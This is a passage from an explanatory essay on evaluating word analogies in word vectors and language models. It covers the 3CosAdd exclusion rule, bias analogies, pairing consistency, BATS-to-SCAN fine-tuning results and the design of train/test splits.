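| Rogers and colleagues | GloVe, BATS | 26.1% | 6.0% |
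| Schluter | GloVe, Google set | 71.9% | 19.4% |
| Nissim and colleagues | Word2vec, Google set | 74% | 21% |

Schluter (2018), in *The word analogy testing caveat*, argues that vectors that truly did well on the test would not need the rule excluding input words. This goes a little too far. When Rogers and colleagues gave credit for a right answer anywhere in the top three, allowing the input words lowered accuracy only from 38.8% to 34.0%. The right word often ranked just behind an input word, so the offset moved the result towards the right word but not far enough to make it the top answer.

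Excluding the three given words from the possible answers is reasonable if the score is meant to show that a program can complete analogies, since, as Linzen notes, a person who understood the task would also rule them out. But the original claim was that relations appear in the vectors as constant offsets. To support that claim, the offset should lead to the right answer without the exclusion.

The rule can also exclude the right answer. Snow and sugar are both white, but given snow:white::sugar:?, the program cannot answer "white". Rogers and colleagues found that accuracy generally rose with the similarity of B and D, but fell to 10% where the two were almost identical. They traced the drop to this rule, because many of those questions had the same word in both places.

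Schluter questions another routine step, scaling every vector to length 1. Without it, accuracy on the Google set fell from 71.9% to 65.3% for GloVe vectors of 300 numbers, and from 46.2% to 20.6% for vectors of 50. In the worked example, scaling the vectors first raises the cosine of "prince" with y to 0.957 and lowers that of "queen" to 0.952, so the answer becomes "prince".

### "Man is to doctor as woman is to nurse"

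The exclusion rule also affected the study of social bias in word vectors, because researchers used the same arithmetic to look for it. The best-known example is the title of a 2016 paper by Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues, *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* The paper's questionnaire for crowd workers also gave "doctor is to man as nurse is to woman" as an example of a stereotype.

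Nissim and colleagues point out that the unbiased answer to man:doctor::woman:? is presumably "doctor", but a rule barred the program from giving that answer. They reran the famous questions with and without this rule. With it, he:doctor::she:? gave "nurse" and man:computer programmer::woman:? gave "homemaker". Without it, the answers were "doctor" and "computer programmer".

The second set of answers doesn't show that the vectors are unbiased. Without the rule, 3CosAdd returns an input word for most questions, and it also completes "man is to king as woman is to" with "king". An answer that the method would give in almost any case is weak evidence about gender. Nissim and colleagues accept that word vectors contain human biases, which other methods have found, but they object to using analogies to detect them.

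Nissim and colleagues also show how much the answers depend on choices that readers rarely see. Bolukbasi's group used its own formula to generate pairs, and it considered only the 50,000 most common words, so "gynecologist", which ranked 51,839th, could not appear. By changing the vocabulary size and one threshold in that formula, Nissim and colleagues got "nurse", "midwife", "gynecologist", "doctors" and "woman" as answers to the same question. Thomas Manzini and colleagues reported in 2019 that their vectors completed "black is to criminal as caucasian is to" with "police". They had accidentally reversed the question, and the vectors had actually produced "caucasian is to criminal as black is to police". They corrected this in later versions of the paper, but the mistake shows how easily someone who expects a biased answer can find one in a list of candidates.

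### Real regularities behind a bad test

These criticisms leave two possibilities open. Word vectors may not represent relations as offsets at all, or they may do so while the test is a poor way of detecting it. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, set out to separate the two. They began by splitting the score into parts. Write o₁ for the offset of the first pair, B − A, and o₂ for the offset of the second, D − C. Leaving aside the lengths of the vectors, the score of the right answer is

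D · (C + o₁) = C · D + o₁ · o₂ + o₁ · C

C · D measures how similar C and D are. The term o₁ · o₂ measures how much the two offsets agree, which is what the test was meant to measure. The term o₁ · C is the same for every candidate, so it cannot affect which one scores highest. For "queen" in the worked example, the terms are 0.81, 0.05 and −0.06, so nearly all of the score comes from the similarity of "king" and "queen". In real data, using Word2vec vectors and the 40 relations in BATS, the average agreement between offsets was positive for every relation but almost always smaller than the similarity of C and D.

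The same algebra explains why C usually wins when the rules allow it. For vectors of length 1, D beats C only if

o₁ · o₂ > 1 − cos(C, D)

The offsets have to agree by more than the distance that separates D from C, and they seldom do. Rogers and colleagues, and Schluter, had suggested that A and B are so close together that the offset nearly vanishes. Fournier and colleagues dispute this. In their data the offsets were about as long as the word vectors themselves, and the trouble was that they pointed in different directions. (The worked example is unrealistic in this respect, since the offset from "man" to "woman" is much shorter than the vector for "king".)

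Offsets that point the same way may still not represent the relation. If the vectors for countries lie in one region and those for capitals in another, every offset from a country to a capital will point in roughly the same direction, including the one from France to Beijing. The vectors would then distinguish countries from capitals without encoding which capital belongs to which country. Fournier and colleagues call this agreement "offset concentration". They use "pairing consistency" for the stronger property that offsets between correctly matched pairs are more nearly parallel than those between mismatched pairs.

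Schluter had raised the same possibility as a theoretical objection. Among word vectors, "Dane" will be near "Frenchman", and "Danish" near "French". If you swap the vectors for "Dane" and "Frenchman", the nationalities are still grouped just as tightly, but the analogy with the languages no longer works. Schluter concluded that analogies come out right more or less by chance. The argument shows that grouping similar words isn't enough to produce pairing consistency, but not that the vectors lack it, because training might line up the pairs for other reasons.

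To find out, Fournier and colleagues took each BATS relation, kept the first words in place and shuffled the second words, so that France might be paired with Beijing. They did this 50 times and compared the offsets of the shuffled pairs with those of the true ones. Their pairing consistency score is the probability that two true offsets are more nearly parallel than two shuffled offsets. A score of 0.5 means that there is no difference, and 1 means complete separation. These are the averages for Word2vec:

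| BATS group | Accuracy with 3CosAdd | Offset similarity, true pairs | Offset similarity, shuffled pairs | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 68.6% | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Derivation | 15.8% | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| World knowledge | 19.8% | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
| Word meaning | 6.3% | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

All four groups score above chance, so the regularities are real, and they are strong for inflection. For world knowledge, shuffling hardly changes how parallel the offsets are, so most of their agreement comes from the grouping of words into classes. World knowledge scores higher than derivation on the standard test but lower on pairing consistency.

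The two measures also rank the vectors differently. Numberbatch, a set of vectors built partly from a database of general knowledge, answered only 6.0% of the derivation questions correctly, compared with Word2vec's 15.8%. Yet its pairing consistency on those relations was 0.805, against 0.679 for Word2vec, and it had the highest consistency of the six sets of vectors in all four groups. A follow-up, *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (2021), also concludes that the vectors encode linguistic regularities but that the 3CosAdd test is not a useful measure of them.

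This supports the early claims much better for grammar than for meaning. A score of 0.559 means that true pairs scored higher in only about 56% of comparisons, compared with 50% by chance. Some individual relations may well do better than their group's average, but the evidence for constant offsets is weakest for relations that depend on word meaning.

### Reading a score that mixes relation and similarity

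A total score on such a test can overstate or understate how well the vectors represent a relation. A method can score 70% on plurals without using the first pair, and vectors that represent a derivational relation well can still score only 6% on it. Reporting the margin over the nearest-neighbour baseline, as Linzen recommends, is much better, but the margin also needs to be interpreted with some care.

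The margin may understate how well the vectors represent a relation. If "man" and "woman" differed only in gender, their vectors would be close together for that reason, so closeness can result from a well-represented relation as well as produce correct answers without one. The margin may also overstate how well the relation is represented. An offset that pointed only from countries in general to capitals in general would beat the baseline on France:Paris::China:?, because it would steer the search towards capitals, and the capital nearest to China is likely to be Beijing. The program would then have used the first pair without representing which city is the capital of which country. Detecting this requires a comparison with mismatched pairs, like the one Fournier and colleagues made.

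None of these measures tests reasoning directly. The vectors store information, but the researcher supplies the steps that turn it into an answer (subtract, add, discard the input words, take the nearest remaining word). The geometry may still be useful for other purposes. *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (Liu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) uses it to predict which answers people rate highly. A language model given the prompt "Paris is to France as Tokyo is to" doesn't have to follow a formula set by the researcher, so it could in principle learn a more general way to complete analogies. Further training on analogies is one way to find out whether it does.

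## Training on one analogy set and testing on another

In 2022 Czinczoll and colleagues gave three language models further training on BATS and then tested them on SCAN. The models' scores more than doubled on BATS but fell by more than half on SCAN. If the models had learned something general about analogy, they should have improved on both sets.

### How the experiment worked

Two of the models were versions of BERT, which Google released in 2018. BERT learned by filling in missing words, using the text on both sides. Multilingual BERT has the same design but learned from Wikipedia in about a hundred languages. The third model, GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, learned by predicting the next word, using only the text before it. All three are small by current standards. For example, the standard version of BERT has 110 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

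Czinczoll and colleagues put every item into the sentence "If A is like B, then C is like D". Because D comes last, GPT-2 could predict it by continuing the sentence, and BERT could predict it by filling the gap. The score was the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), with credit only for the top ten answers. If the right answer had several tokens, which are words or pieces of words, only the first had to match.

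The researchers split BATS into 70% for training, 15% for validation (checking progress during training) and 15% for testing. Each word pair went into only one part, but a test pair could have the same relation as pairs in the training part. The models went through the training items four times (four epochs).

Training repeats a small set of words many times. If 35 of the 50 pairs for each relation are used for training, they form 35 × 34 = 1,190 items, or 47,600 for all 40 relations. The second word of each pair is then the right answer 34 times per epoch, or 136 times over four epochs.

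Czinczoll and colleagues predicted beforehand that if BATS and SCAN require the same ability, models that improve on BATS should also improve on SCAN. This is the coaching check that Cronbach and Meehl described, with SCAN in place of the pupil's schoolwork. Anyone who cites a BATS score as evidence of analogical reasoning assumes that the score helps predict performance on analogies outside BATS, and the experiment tests that assumption.

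### Scores before and after training

| Model | BATS before | BATS after | SCAN before | SCAN after | Change on SCAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | .207 | .592 | .044 | .019 | −57% |
| GPT-2 | .098 | .384 | .057 | .022 | −61% |
| Multilingual BERT | .205 | .499 | .041 | .020 | −51% |

GPT-2 had the lowest score on BATS and the highest on SCAN, both before and after training. Two tests of the same ability would be expected to rank models similarly, so this result hints that BATS and SCAN measure different abilities. It is weak evidence, because the comparison covers only three models and their SCAN scores differed little.

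The relative fall was larger on SCAN's metaphors than on its scientific analogies. The models had also scored lower on metaphors in general. *Can language models learn analogical reasoning?* reports that Czinczoll and colleagues attributed this to metaphors being more abstract. That explanation may not hold for other kinds of test. Petersen and van der Plas trained BERT on analogies, including some from SCAN, and then had it choose between a true and a false analogy. It was right on 86% of the metaphors and 81% of the scientific analogies. Only 12 of SCAN's 65 mappings are scientific, so a few mappings could account for either difference.

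The gains on BATS are far too large to be due to chance. A strict comparison would use the same test items before and after training, since scores for the whole of BATS and for the held-out part average over different questions. But the choice of items can't explain a rise from .207 to .592. The held-out part would contain about 300 word pairs, so the sampling error would be about .03 even if only the pairs, and not the questions built from them, counted as independent.

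The drops in SCAN scores warrant more caution. If the scores cover all 449 items, BERT's total fell from about 20 points before training to 8.5 afterwards. That could happen if BERT stopped ranking the right word first on just 11 items.

In a rough calculation, the fall is 2.1 standard errors for BERT, 2.7 for GPT-2 and 1.8 for multilingual BERT, where about 2 is the usual threshold for statistical significance. The calculation treats the items as independent and assumes that the models earned all their credit from first-place answers, which is the case where scores vary most. The true standard errors would be smaller if some credit came from lower ranks, or if the models tended to do well on the same items both times. They would be larger if items from the same mapping tended to succeed or fail together, which is likely, since each mapping supplies about seven items. So the fall is probably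 real, at least for GPT-2, but its exact size is uncertain. The evidence that training brought no improvement on SCAN is much stronger.

### Are the two kinds of analogy inherently different?

Czinczoll and colleagues concluded that BATS and SCAN contain inherently different types of analogy, and that BATS poorly represents how people use analogy. Petersen and colleagues reach much the same conclusion in their 2026 survey, adding that analogies about meaning require a grasp of more abstract relations. They also cite Yuan and colleagues (2024), who found a similar result with BATS.

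The contents of the two sets make this conclusion plausible. However, a difference between the two skills would explain why training on one set didn't help with the other, but not why it made the models worse at SCAN. Something about the training must have caused the decline, and it may have had little to do with the nature of the analogies.

The conclusion also doesn't separate BATS's grammatical relations from its semantic ones. The models trained on both together, so the result can't show whether the harm came from training on pairs like student:students, pairs like Athens:Greece, or both.

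### What "is like" means

One likely cause is the wording of the sentences. "If argument is like war, then debater is like combatant" is slightly clumsy but makes sense. "If France is like Paris, then Germany is like Berlin" doesn't make sense, because France isn't like Paris. To do well on BATS, a model has to learn that "is like" can mean "has as its capital", "has as its plural" or "is the opposite of". After training on tens of thousands of such sentences, it may complete "debater is like" with a closely related word, such as "debaters" or "speaker", instead of the right answer, "combatant", which comes from the subject of war.

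This could also explain much of the improvement on BATS. GPT-2 did well on the four-option version of BATS in 2021 without any further training. Choosing from four options is much easier than producing a word, but an MRR of .098 still seems low for a model that had so much of the relevant information. Part of what it learned from the further training may have been what kind of answer the odd sentence required.

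Petersen and van der Plas provide evidence that the arrangement of the words matters. They trained BERT to tell true analogies from false ones by comparing differences between word vectors. One version compared differences within each subject, such as sun − planet and nucleus − electron. Another compared differences across subjects, such as sun − nucleus and planet − electron. Both versions trained on the same mixture of SCAN and exam questions. Half of the items were false, so guessing would score 50%.

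On SCAN items that it had not trained on, the within-subject version rose from 52% to 82%, while the cross-subject version rose only from 49% to 52%. Some of the larger gain may come from familiar vocabulary, because words in the test items could also appear in training items, but that was true of both versions and only the within-subject one improved much. In the experiment by Czinczoll and colleagues, the models were trained on within-subject pairs (France:Paris) and then tested on cross-subject pairs (argument:war), the kind that BERT barely learned here.

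Czinczoll and colleagues could fairly reply that a solver who used the first pair would see that argument and war are not related as France and Paris are, and would adjust. If training on BATS leaves a model applying the wrong kind of relation, they could say, the model has learned a habit rather than a flexible skill. That criticism of BATS seems right to me, but it is different from claiming that the two sets contain different kinds of analogy. The same habit might disappear if the training sentences were worded differently.

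### Answer habits and forgetting

The training may also have changed which words the models tended to produce. The models were trained on each answer up to 136 times, which could have led them to favour the words in BATS, or at least words of the same types, such as plurals, capitals and names of categories. This preference would help on the held-out BATS items, whose answers are of the same types, and push words like "battleground" out of the top ten on SCAN. If a count of the trained models' wrong answers on SCAN showed that many were BATS words or inflected forms of C, this preference would be the likely cause.

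Fine-tuning on one task can also do more general damage by making a model worse at others, which is called forgetting. Fine-tuning on analogies does not always cause it. Petersen and van der Plas tested their within-subject version of BERT on three lists of word pairs that people had rated for similarity or relatedness. Its correlation with the human ratings rose from 0.17 to 0.33 on one list and from 0.27 to 0.31 on another, and stayed at 0.27 on the third.

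That result makes forgetting less likely but doesn't rule it out for the BATS experiment. Petersen and van der Plas used fewer than 5,000 items and three epochs, compared with perhaps 47,600 items and four epochs in the BATS experiment. They also trained BERT to compare pairs of words, whereas Czinczoll and colleagues trained it to produce words, which affects its choice of words more directly.

### Scores near zero

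SCAN scores were already very low before training, though above chance. BERT chooses among about 30,000 tokens, so random guesses would earn an MRR of roughly .0001, and even its score after training was nearly 200 times that. Changes in such low scores are hard to interpret because the MRR counts a right answer only if it ranks in the top ten. Suppose the right words for three items rank 2nd, 300th and 4,000th before training, and 12th, 15th and 20th afterwards. The MRR falls from .167 to zero, although two of the three answers have moved much closer to the top. The median rank of the right answer, or its average probability, would show such a change.

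Testing BERT in a different format shows that it had more relevant information than its score of .044 suggests. Ushio and colleagues turned both sets into multiple-choice questions. Without further training, standard BERT scored 48.4% on BATS, where guessing would score 25%, and 14.5% on SCAN, where guessing would score 2.5%. The model only had to recognise the answer, and their version of SCAN may have been easier because it used within-subject pairs.

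Missing knowledge could explain low scores on SCAN before a model is trained on analogies, since a model that knows little about debating or warfare can't match their parts. But missing knowledge can't explain why scores fall after that training, unless the training also removed knowledge, which is the forgetting explanation. SCAN's words also aren't especially rare. Petersen and van der Plas estimate that they appeared about twice as often in BERT's original training text as the words in the SAT questions.

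Scoring only the first token is more likely to have inflated the gain on BATS than to have caused the fall on SCAN. Some BATS relations add a prefix, as in marry:remarry. If a model's tokenizer makes "re" a separate token, the model can get full credit for answering "re" without producing the rest of the word. On SCAN, the same scoring rule applied before and after training, and BERT's vocabulary contains more than 90% of the terms.

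### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Several of these explanations may be true at once. The experiment can't distinguish between them because it compared trained models only with untrained ones. Experiments with other training conditions could, and most would take little compute on models of this size.

| Training or test condition | How to read the result |
|---|---|
| Train on shuffled BATS, such as France:Paris::Germany:Lima | An equal fall on SCAN would point to the sentence, answer habits or forgetting, since the items no longer contain a consistent analogy |
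| Train on BATS with the middle terms swapped, such as France:Germany::Paris:Berlin | A smaller fall, or a rise, would point to the arrangement of the words |
| Train on ordinary sentences for the same number of steps | An equal fall would point to forgetting |
| Train on only the word-form half of BATS, or only the other half | A fall after just one of them would show which material does the harm |
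| Train on SCAN and test on BATS | A rise would suggest that the skills overlap in one direction |
| Give both sets the same number of answer options | A fall that disappears would point to the way models produce answers |

The most important condition is the shuffled one, which swaps answers only within a relation, as in the example. The sentence and the type of answer stay the same, but countries are no longer matched with their own capitals. If SCAN scores fell just as far after this training, the original fall would not be evidence about the kinds of analogy in the two sets. If they fell much less, learning the true pairings would have contributed to the original fall.

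Swapping the middle terms produces "If France is like Germany, then Paris is like Berlin", where "is like" means nearly the same thing as in the SCAN sentences. The swap doesn't work for every item. Petersen and colleagues point out that Lima:Peru::Cuzco:Peru becomes Lima:Cuzco::Peru:Peru, which pairs two different cities with two identical countries. An experimenter would have to leave such items out.

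The reverse direction is also worth testing. Training on SCAN might help with BATS, even though training on BATS doesn't help with SCAN, because the skill of building whole mappings presumably includes the skill of applying single relations. A fair comparison would need training sets of the same size. Seventy percent of SCAN is only about 314 items, so another group of models should train on 314 items from BATS.

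The closest existing result comes from Petersen and van der Plas, who trained BERT on a mix of about 63% SCAN and the rest exam questions. This training raised the model's accuracy from 53% to 69% on a psychologists' test it had not seen. But that test wasn't BATS, and some of the gain may have come from the exam questions.

SCAN and BATS also need more in common than a multiple-choice format, because in the version by Ushio and colleagues, SCAN questions have far more options than BATS questions. Scores before and after training would be much easier to compare if every question had four options and the wrong answers were equally tempting in both sets.

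### What follows about BATS, and about the models

Although the cause of the fall is unknown, the experiment supports fairly well the conclusion that a large gain on BATS is not, by itself, evidence of a general skill at analogy. BERT's BATS score nearly tripled, while its score on a set built from other analogies did not rise. The models may still have learned something general that the sentence or the scoring hid. Even then, someone who saw only the BATS scores could not tell whether a model had gained a general skill or had just become good at BATS.

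The experiment measured the effect of one kind of training, using one sentence and one scoring rule, so it does not show that the models cannot reason by analogy. A model that fails to produce "combatant" may still recognise the correspondence, and BERT's multiple-choice results suggest that it sometimes could. Other training on single relations may help with SCAN. Ushio and colleagues trained a model related to BERT on the relations in SemEval-2012 Task 2, and its accuracy on their version of SCAN more than doubled, though they also changed how it chose its answers.

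The result is even weaker evidence about language models in general, because these three date from 2018 and 2019. Larger models did not always do better on SCAN. In Ushio and colleagues' multiple-choice comparison, OPT, a 2022 model with 30 billion parameters, scored 71.5% on BATS but only 10.5% on SCAN, where the much smaller BERT did better. That comparison involved no training on analogies, so it doesn't repeat the experiment. Petersen and colleagues mention no repetition on current models in their 2026 survey.

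Current models do well on at least some word analogies. Liu and colleagues gave people and language models four-term problems from a 2020 study, and raters reliably judged the models' answers to be better. The models relied less than people did on words that come easily to mind, and their answers fitted the offset between the first two words more closely. Their advantage did not come from greater sensitivity to the similarity between neighbouring words. These problems don't require a whole mapping, so the results don't show how current models would do on SCAN, or whether training on BATS would still make them worse at it.

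## How the train/test split limits what a score can show

After training, BERT scored .592 on word pairs that were not in its training items, so it had learned more than a list of answers. How much more depends on what else the training and test items had in common. A held-out score is evidence of generalisation only to what the split kept out of training. If the split separates only word pairs, a high score shows that the model can handle new word pairs, but it isn't evidence that the model can handle new relations, because the test contains none.

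A split of four-term analogies can make any of five things new in the test:

| New in the test | Example | What a model could have learned and still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Athens:Greece::Lima:Peru, after training on both pairs in other items | A list of word pairs |
| Word pair | Peru:Spanish, after training on Bolivia:Spanish | Which answers are common for each relation |
| Word | Nairobi:Kenya, after training on other capitals and countries | One rule for each relation in the training set |
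| Relation | cat:kitten, after training on capitals and plurals | How to infer a simple relation from one pair, in one kind of sentence |
| Dataset | SCAN, after training on BATS | Whatever the two datasets share |

### Items and pairs in BATS

BATS has 2,000 word pairs, 50 for each of 40 relations. It combines each pair with the 49 others that have the same relation, which makes 98,000 items. Each pair occurs in 98 of them, 49 times as the first pair and 49 times as the second.

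If an experimenter shuffles the items and trains a model on 70% of them, the model will almost certainly train on all 2,000 pairs. A pair stays unseen only if all 98 items that contain it fall in the other 30%, which has a probability of 0.3⁹⁸, or about 1 in 10⁵¹. Even if the model trained on just 5% of the items, only about 13 pairs would remain unseen. A model could therefore answer nearly every test question by memorising the pairs.

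Czinczoll and colleagues avoided this problem by splitting the pairs, but this kind of split wastes data. With 35, 8 and 7 pairs from each relation in the three parts, the experimenter has to discard 46,480 items, nearly half of BATS, because they combine pairs from different parts.

The training and test sets can share words even when they share no pairs. BATS pairs countries with both their capitals and their languages, and animals with their young, their sounds and their shelters. Gladkova and colleagues illustrate all six verb relations with forms of "follow", so a model tested on follow:followed may have trained on follow:following and following:followed. Some answers also recur within a relation, so a model that has learned to answer "Spanish" to many questions about languages can be right about Peru without having learned which language is spoken there.

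### Lexical memorisation

In *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?*, Levy, Remus and colleagues (2015) measured how much a score can gain from what they call lexical memorisation, which is learning that a specific word in a specific position predicts the label. They studied classifiers that learned from word vectors and labelled pairs to decide whether one word implies another, as "cat" implies "animal". If most pairs ending in "animal" are true, a classifier can learn to accept any pair that ends in "animal".

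They first split five datasets at random, with 70% of the pairs for training, 5% for validation and 25% for testing. One classifier received only the identity of the second word, and another also received word vectors. Then they divided the vocabulary so that no word appeared in both training and test pairs, which meant discarding about half of each dataset. The scores are F1, which combines the share of accepted pairs that are true with the share of true pairs that the classifier accepts, and has a maximum of 1.

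| Dataset | Random split, second word's identity only | Random split, vectors added | Separate words, best classifier | Separate words, second word's vector only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kotlerman 2010 | .346 | .437 | .408 | .375 |
| BLESS 2011 | .960 | .960 | .665 | .637 |
| Baroni 2012 | .638 | .802 | .774 | .663 |
| Turney 2014 | .644 | .747 | .696 | .649 |
| Levy 2014 | .302 | .370 | .324 | .324 |

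On BLESS, the largest dataset, the classifier that saw only the second word did as well as the one that saw both. The best score on BLESS fell from .960 to .665 when the training and test sets shared no words. The smaller training set may account for some of that fall, but it can't explain the last column, where the classifier that saw only the second word still came within five points of the best one on four of the five datasets.

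Levy and colleagues then recombined words from true pairs into false ones such as banana:animal. Across all datasets and classifiers, false pairs were accepted at about 0.935 times the rate of true pairs, so a classifier that accepted 80% of the true pairs would accept about 75% of the false ones. The classifiers had learned to recognize category words, and their decisions depended little on whether the two words belonged together.

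The mathematics explains why. Write x and y for the words of a new pair and xₛ and yₛ for those of a training pair. A linear classifier that receives the two vectors side by side compares the pairs by computing

x · xₛ + y · yₛ

This compares first words with first words and second words with second words. No term compares x with y, so the classifier cannot detect that a banana is not an animal. When Levy and colleagues added such a term, the ratio fell from 0.935 to 0.618, but the F1 scores improved only slightly.

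*Take and Took, Gaggle and Goose, Book and Read* (2015) reports a similar weakness in classifiers trained on vector offsets. When the training and test sets shared no words, the classifiers accepted more false pairs as the test included more random pairs. Adding random pairs to the training data reduced these errors, but the classifiers then missed many true pairs.

The train/test split also affects language models' scores. Roussinov, Sharoff and Puchnina (2023), in *Fine-tuning language models to recognize semantic relations*, trained the language models BERT and T5 to name the relation between two words. The models came close to human accuracy on the standard datasets but stayed well below it when the training and test sets shared no words.

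### How strict should a split by words be?

Putting different words in the training and test sets may not be enough if variants of the same word appear in both. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) describes classifiers that sort a language model's tokens into categories. Under an ordinary random split, 37% of the test tokens that belonged to a category had a variant of the same dictionary word in the training data. Keeping all variants of a word in the same set lowered the classifiers' median accuracy for one small model only slightly, from .874 to .841. But for one category, nouns for relations, accuracy fell to the chance level of .500, so all of the earlier success there came from variants. BATS is especially prone to this problem because a quarter of its relations link inflected forms of the same word.

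There is also a case against separating words at all. Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan (2016), in *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method*, point out that in practical use, at least one of the two words has usually appeared in the program's training data, so it is useful for the program to have learned that "animal" is often a category. Separation also reduced their dataset from 70,679 pairs to 28,295. *HyperLex* (2016), a dataset of word pairs rated for how far one is a type of the other, comes with both kinds of split for these reasons.

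This is a good argument for someone building a dictionary, but it doesn't help show that a model reasons about relations, because a test of that has to rule out prior knowledge of which answers are common.

### A solver with forty rules

Even if no pair or word appears in both the training and test sets, a model can pass a BATS test in two steps. It identifies which of the 40 relations links A and B, then applies a stored rule for that relation to C. Given Athens:Greece::Nairobi:?, it would classify the first pair as "capital of" and then find the country whose capital is Nairobi.

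Programs for the second step already exist. *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning* (Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka, 2016) introduced LRCos, which looks for a word of the right kind near C. For each relation, LRCos was trained on 48 of the 50 word pairs and tested on the other two. With one set of Word2vec vectors, it scored 87.2% on inflections. LRCos doesn't need to identify the relation from a single pair, because the experimenter supplies a list of examples.

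A language model could realistically store a separate rule for each relation, at least for grammar. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) examined how the language model GPT-J gets from the first word of a BATS pair to the second. For many grammatical relations, multiplying the model's internal vector for the first word by one fixed matrix per relation gave a good approximation.

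Such a solver uses the first pair only as a label for the relation. Identifying one of 40 equally common relations takes log₂ 40, or about 5.3, bits. A solver trained with a number from 1 to 40 in place of the first pair could do just as well.

This counts as analogical reasoning under the less demanding definition, which requires only applying a known relation to a new word. The solver can do this even with words that were not in the training items. People presumably also rely on relations they already know for capitals and plurals, rather than working them out each time.

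Czinczoll and colleagues wrote that a model with a general skill at analogy must also understand new relations "on-the-fly". A solver that had stored one rule for each of the 40 BATS relations would have no rule for a new one. But every relation in their BATS test also appeared in training, so BERT's score of .592 can't show whether it had learned a general skill or 40 separate rules. Later experiments did test relations outside the training set, including those in *Can language models learn analogical reasoning?* and one in which Ushio and colleagues removed a relation from RelBERT's training data.

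### Standard, random and adversarial splits

After deciding what to separate, researchers still have to assign examples to the training and test sets. Many fields use a standard split so that results are comparable. Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, tested whether rankings based on one such split were reliable. They retrained six programs that label each word in a sentence as a noun, verb and so on. On the standard split of a collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles, every difference between programs was statistically significant.

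Gorman and Bedrick then repeated the comparison on 20 random splits. The Stanford tagger, which had beaten LAPOS on the standard split, was significantly better on only one and worse on two. On a relabeled version of the articles, it was significantly better on none and worse on 14. They recommended testing any claimed improvement on many random splits. Szymański and Gorman (2020) extended the idea to repeated splits of several datasets.

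Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, argued that random splits make programs look too good. On seven tasks, they compared several kinds of split with newly collected text of the same general type. In one task, detecting whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, a classifier based on BERT eliminated 81% of the errors expected from guessing when the split was random, but only 45% on new books. The figure was 70% when the classifier was trained on shorter sentences and tested on long ones, and 71% with adversarial splits, which make the test sentences as different as possible from the training sentences. Adversarial splits gave the most realistic estimates overall, but even they were too optimistic on four of the seven tasks.

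The choice of split could also change which program looked better. Removing one component from a word-labelling program lowered its score from .962 to .952 on random splits but raised it from .927 to .930 on new text. Søgaard and colleagues recommended using several independent test sets, or several deliberately biased splits if those aren't available.

The two recommendations are compatible, because repeating a random split shows whether a result depends on how the items happened to be divided, and changing the material shows whether the result holds elsewhere. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026), a review of 257 papers, concludes that no single split is right for all purposes and that researchers should choose one to suit the test. To support a claim about new relations, the training and test sets should contain different relations. The experimenter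 should also repeat the split with different relations held out, because some are much easier than others.

### Recent tests of generalisation

A split by vocabulary can fail to expose a serious shortcut in current language models. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, studied a small Llama model that failed to recognise contradictions. It accepted, for example, that if Alice is married to Bob, then Alice is married to Alice. Adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations raised its accuracy on such problems from zero to 100%. The improvement appeared to generalise because the names and relation words differed between the parts of the dataset.

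Yuan and Vlachos then applied the same vector to rules the model already handled well, such as "if Alice is a friend of Bob, then Bob is a friend of Alice". Accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%. The vector had pushed the model towards answering "contradiction", and this became clear only when they tested it on other rules. Answer habits learned from BATS would be a similar shortcut, and they are one possible cause of the fall on SCAN.

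A failure to generalise is also hard to interpret unless the model has learned the original task. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) trains models on problems with short solutions and tests them on problems with longer ones. To confirm that each model has learned the original task, it first requires a score of at least 99% on new problems with solutions of the same length as those in training.

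Testing on a new dataset can expose a model's reliance on clues that run through a whole collection. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) studies classifiers that estimate how well someone writes in a foreign language. Exam boards set different topics for different levels, so a classifier can predict the level from the topic instead of the writer's skill. The experimenters therefore tested the classifiers on a collection of texts they had left out of training entirely.

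Researchers can report overlap that they cannot avoid. *MetroLLM-Bench* (2026), a test for models that run transit ticket kiosks, kept 238 cases out of training. Of the 149 that could be checked for one kind of structural overlap, 90 had at least one close counterpart in the training data. Researchers using BATS could likewise report how many test words appear in training pairs.

### A split that tests transfer across relations

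Holding out single BATS relations would not be enough. A model trained on follow:following and following:followed could combine the two to answer follow:followed. The experimenter should therefore hold out related relations together. BATS has about 22 such families:

- 3 for the inflection of nouns, adjectives and verbs
- 10 for the prefixes and suffixes
- 4 for kinds, parts, synonyms and antonyms
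- 5 for geography, people, animals, colours and male/female pairs

Some words will still appear in more than one family, so the experimenter should remove any training pair that contains a test word or a variant of one.

The number of families matters more than the number of pairs, because relations differ so much in difficulty. Drozd and colleagues found that accuracy on the relations in the Google set had a standard deviation of 17 to 28 percentage points. No one has measured how much the gains from training vary, but 20 points between families and 50 points between single pairs are reasonable guesses. With k families and m test pairs in each, the standard error of the average gain is then

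√((20² + 50²/m) / k)

The last column below gives the smallest true gain that the experiment would detect 80% of the time at the 5% significance level.

| Families | Pairs in each | Total pairs | Standard error (points) | Detectable gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50 | 400 | 7.5 | 21 |
| 22 | 50 | 1,100 | 4.5 | 13 |
| 40 | 50 | 2,000 | 3.4 | 9 |
| 40 | 30 | 1,200 | 3.5 | 10 |
| 80 | 15 | 1,200 | 2.7 | 7 |

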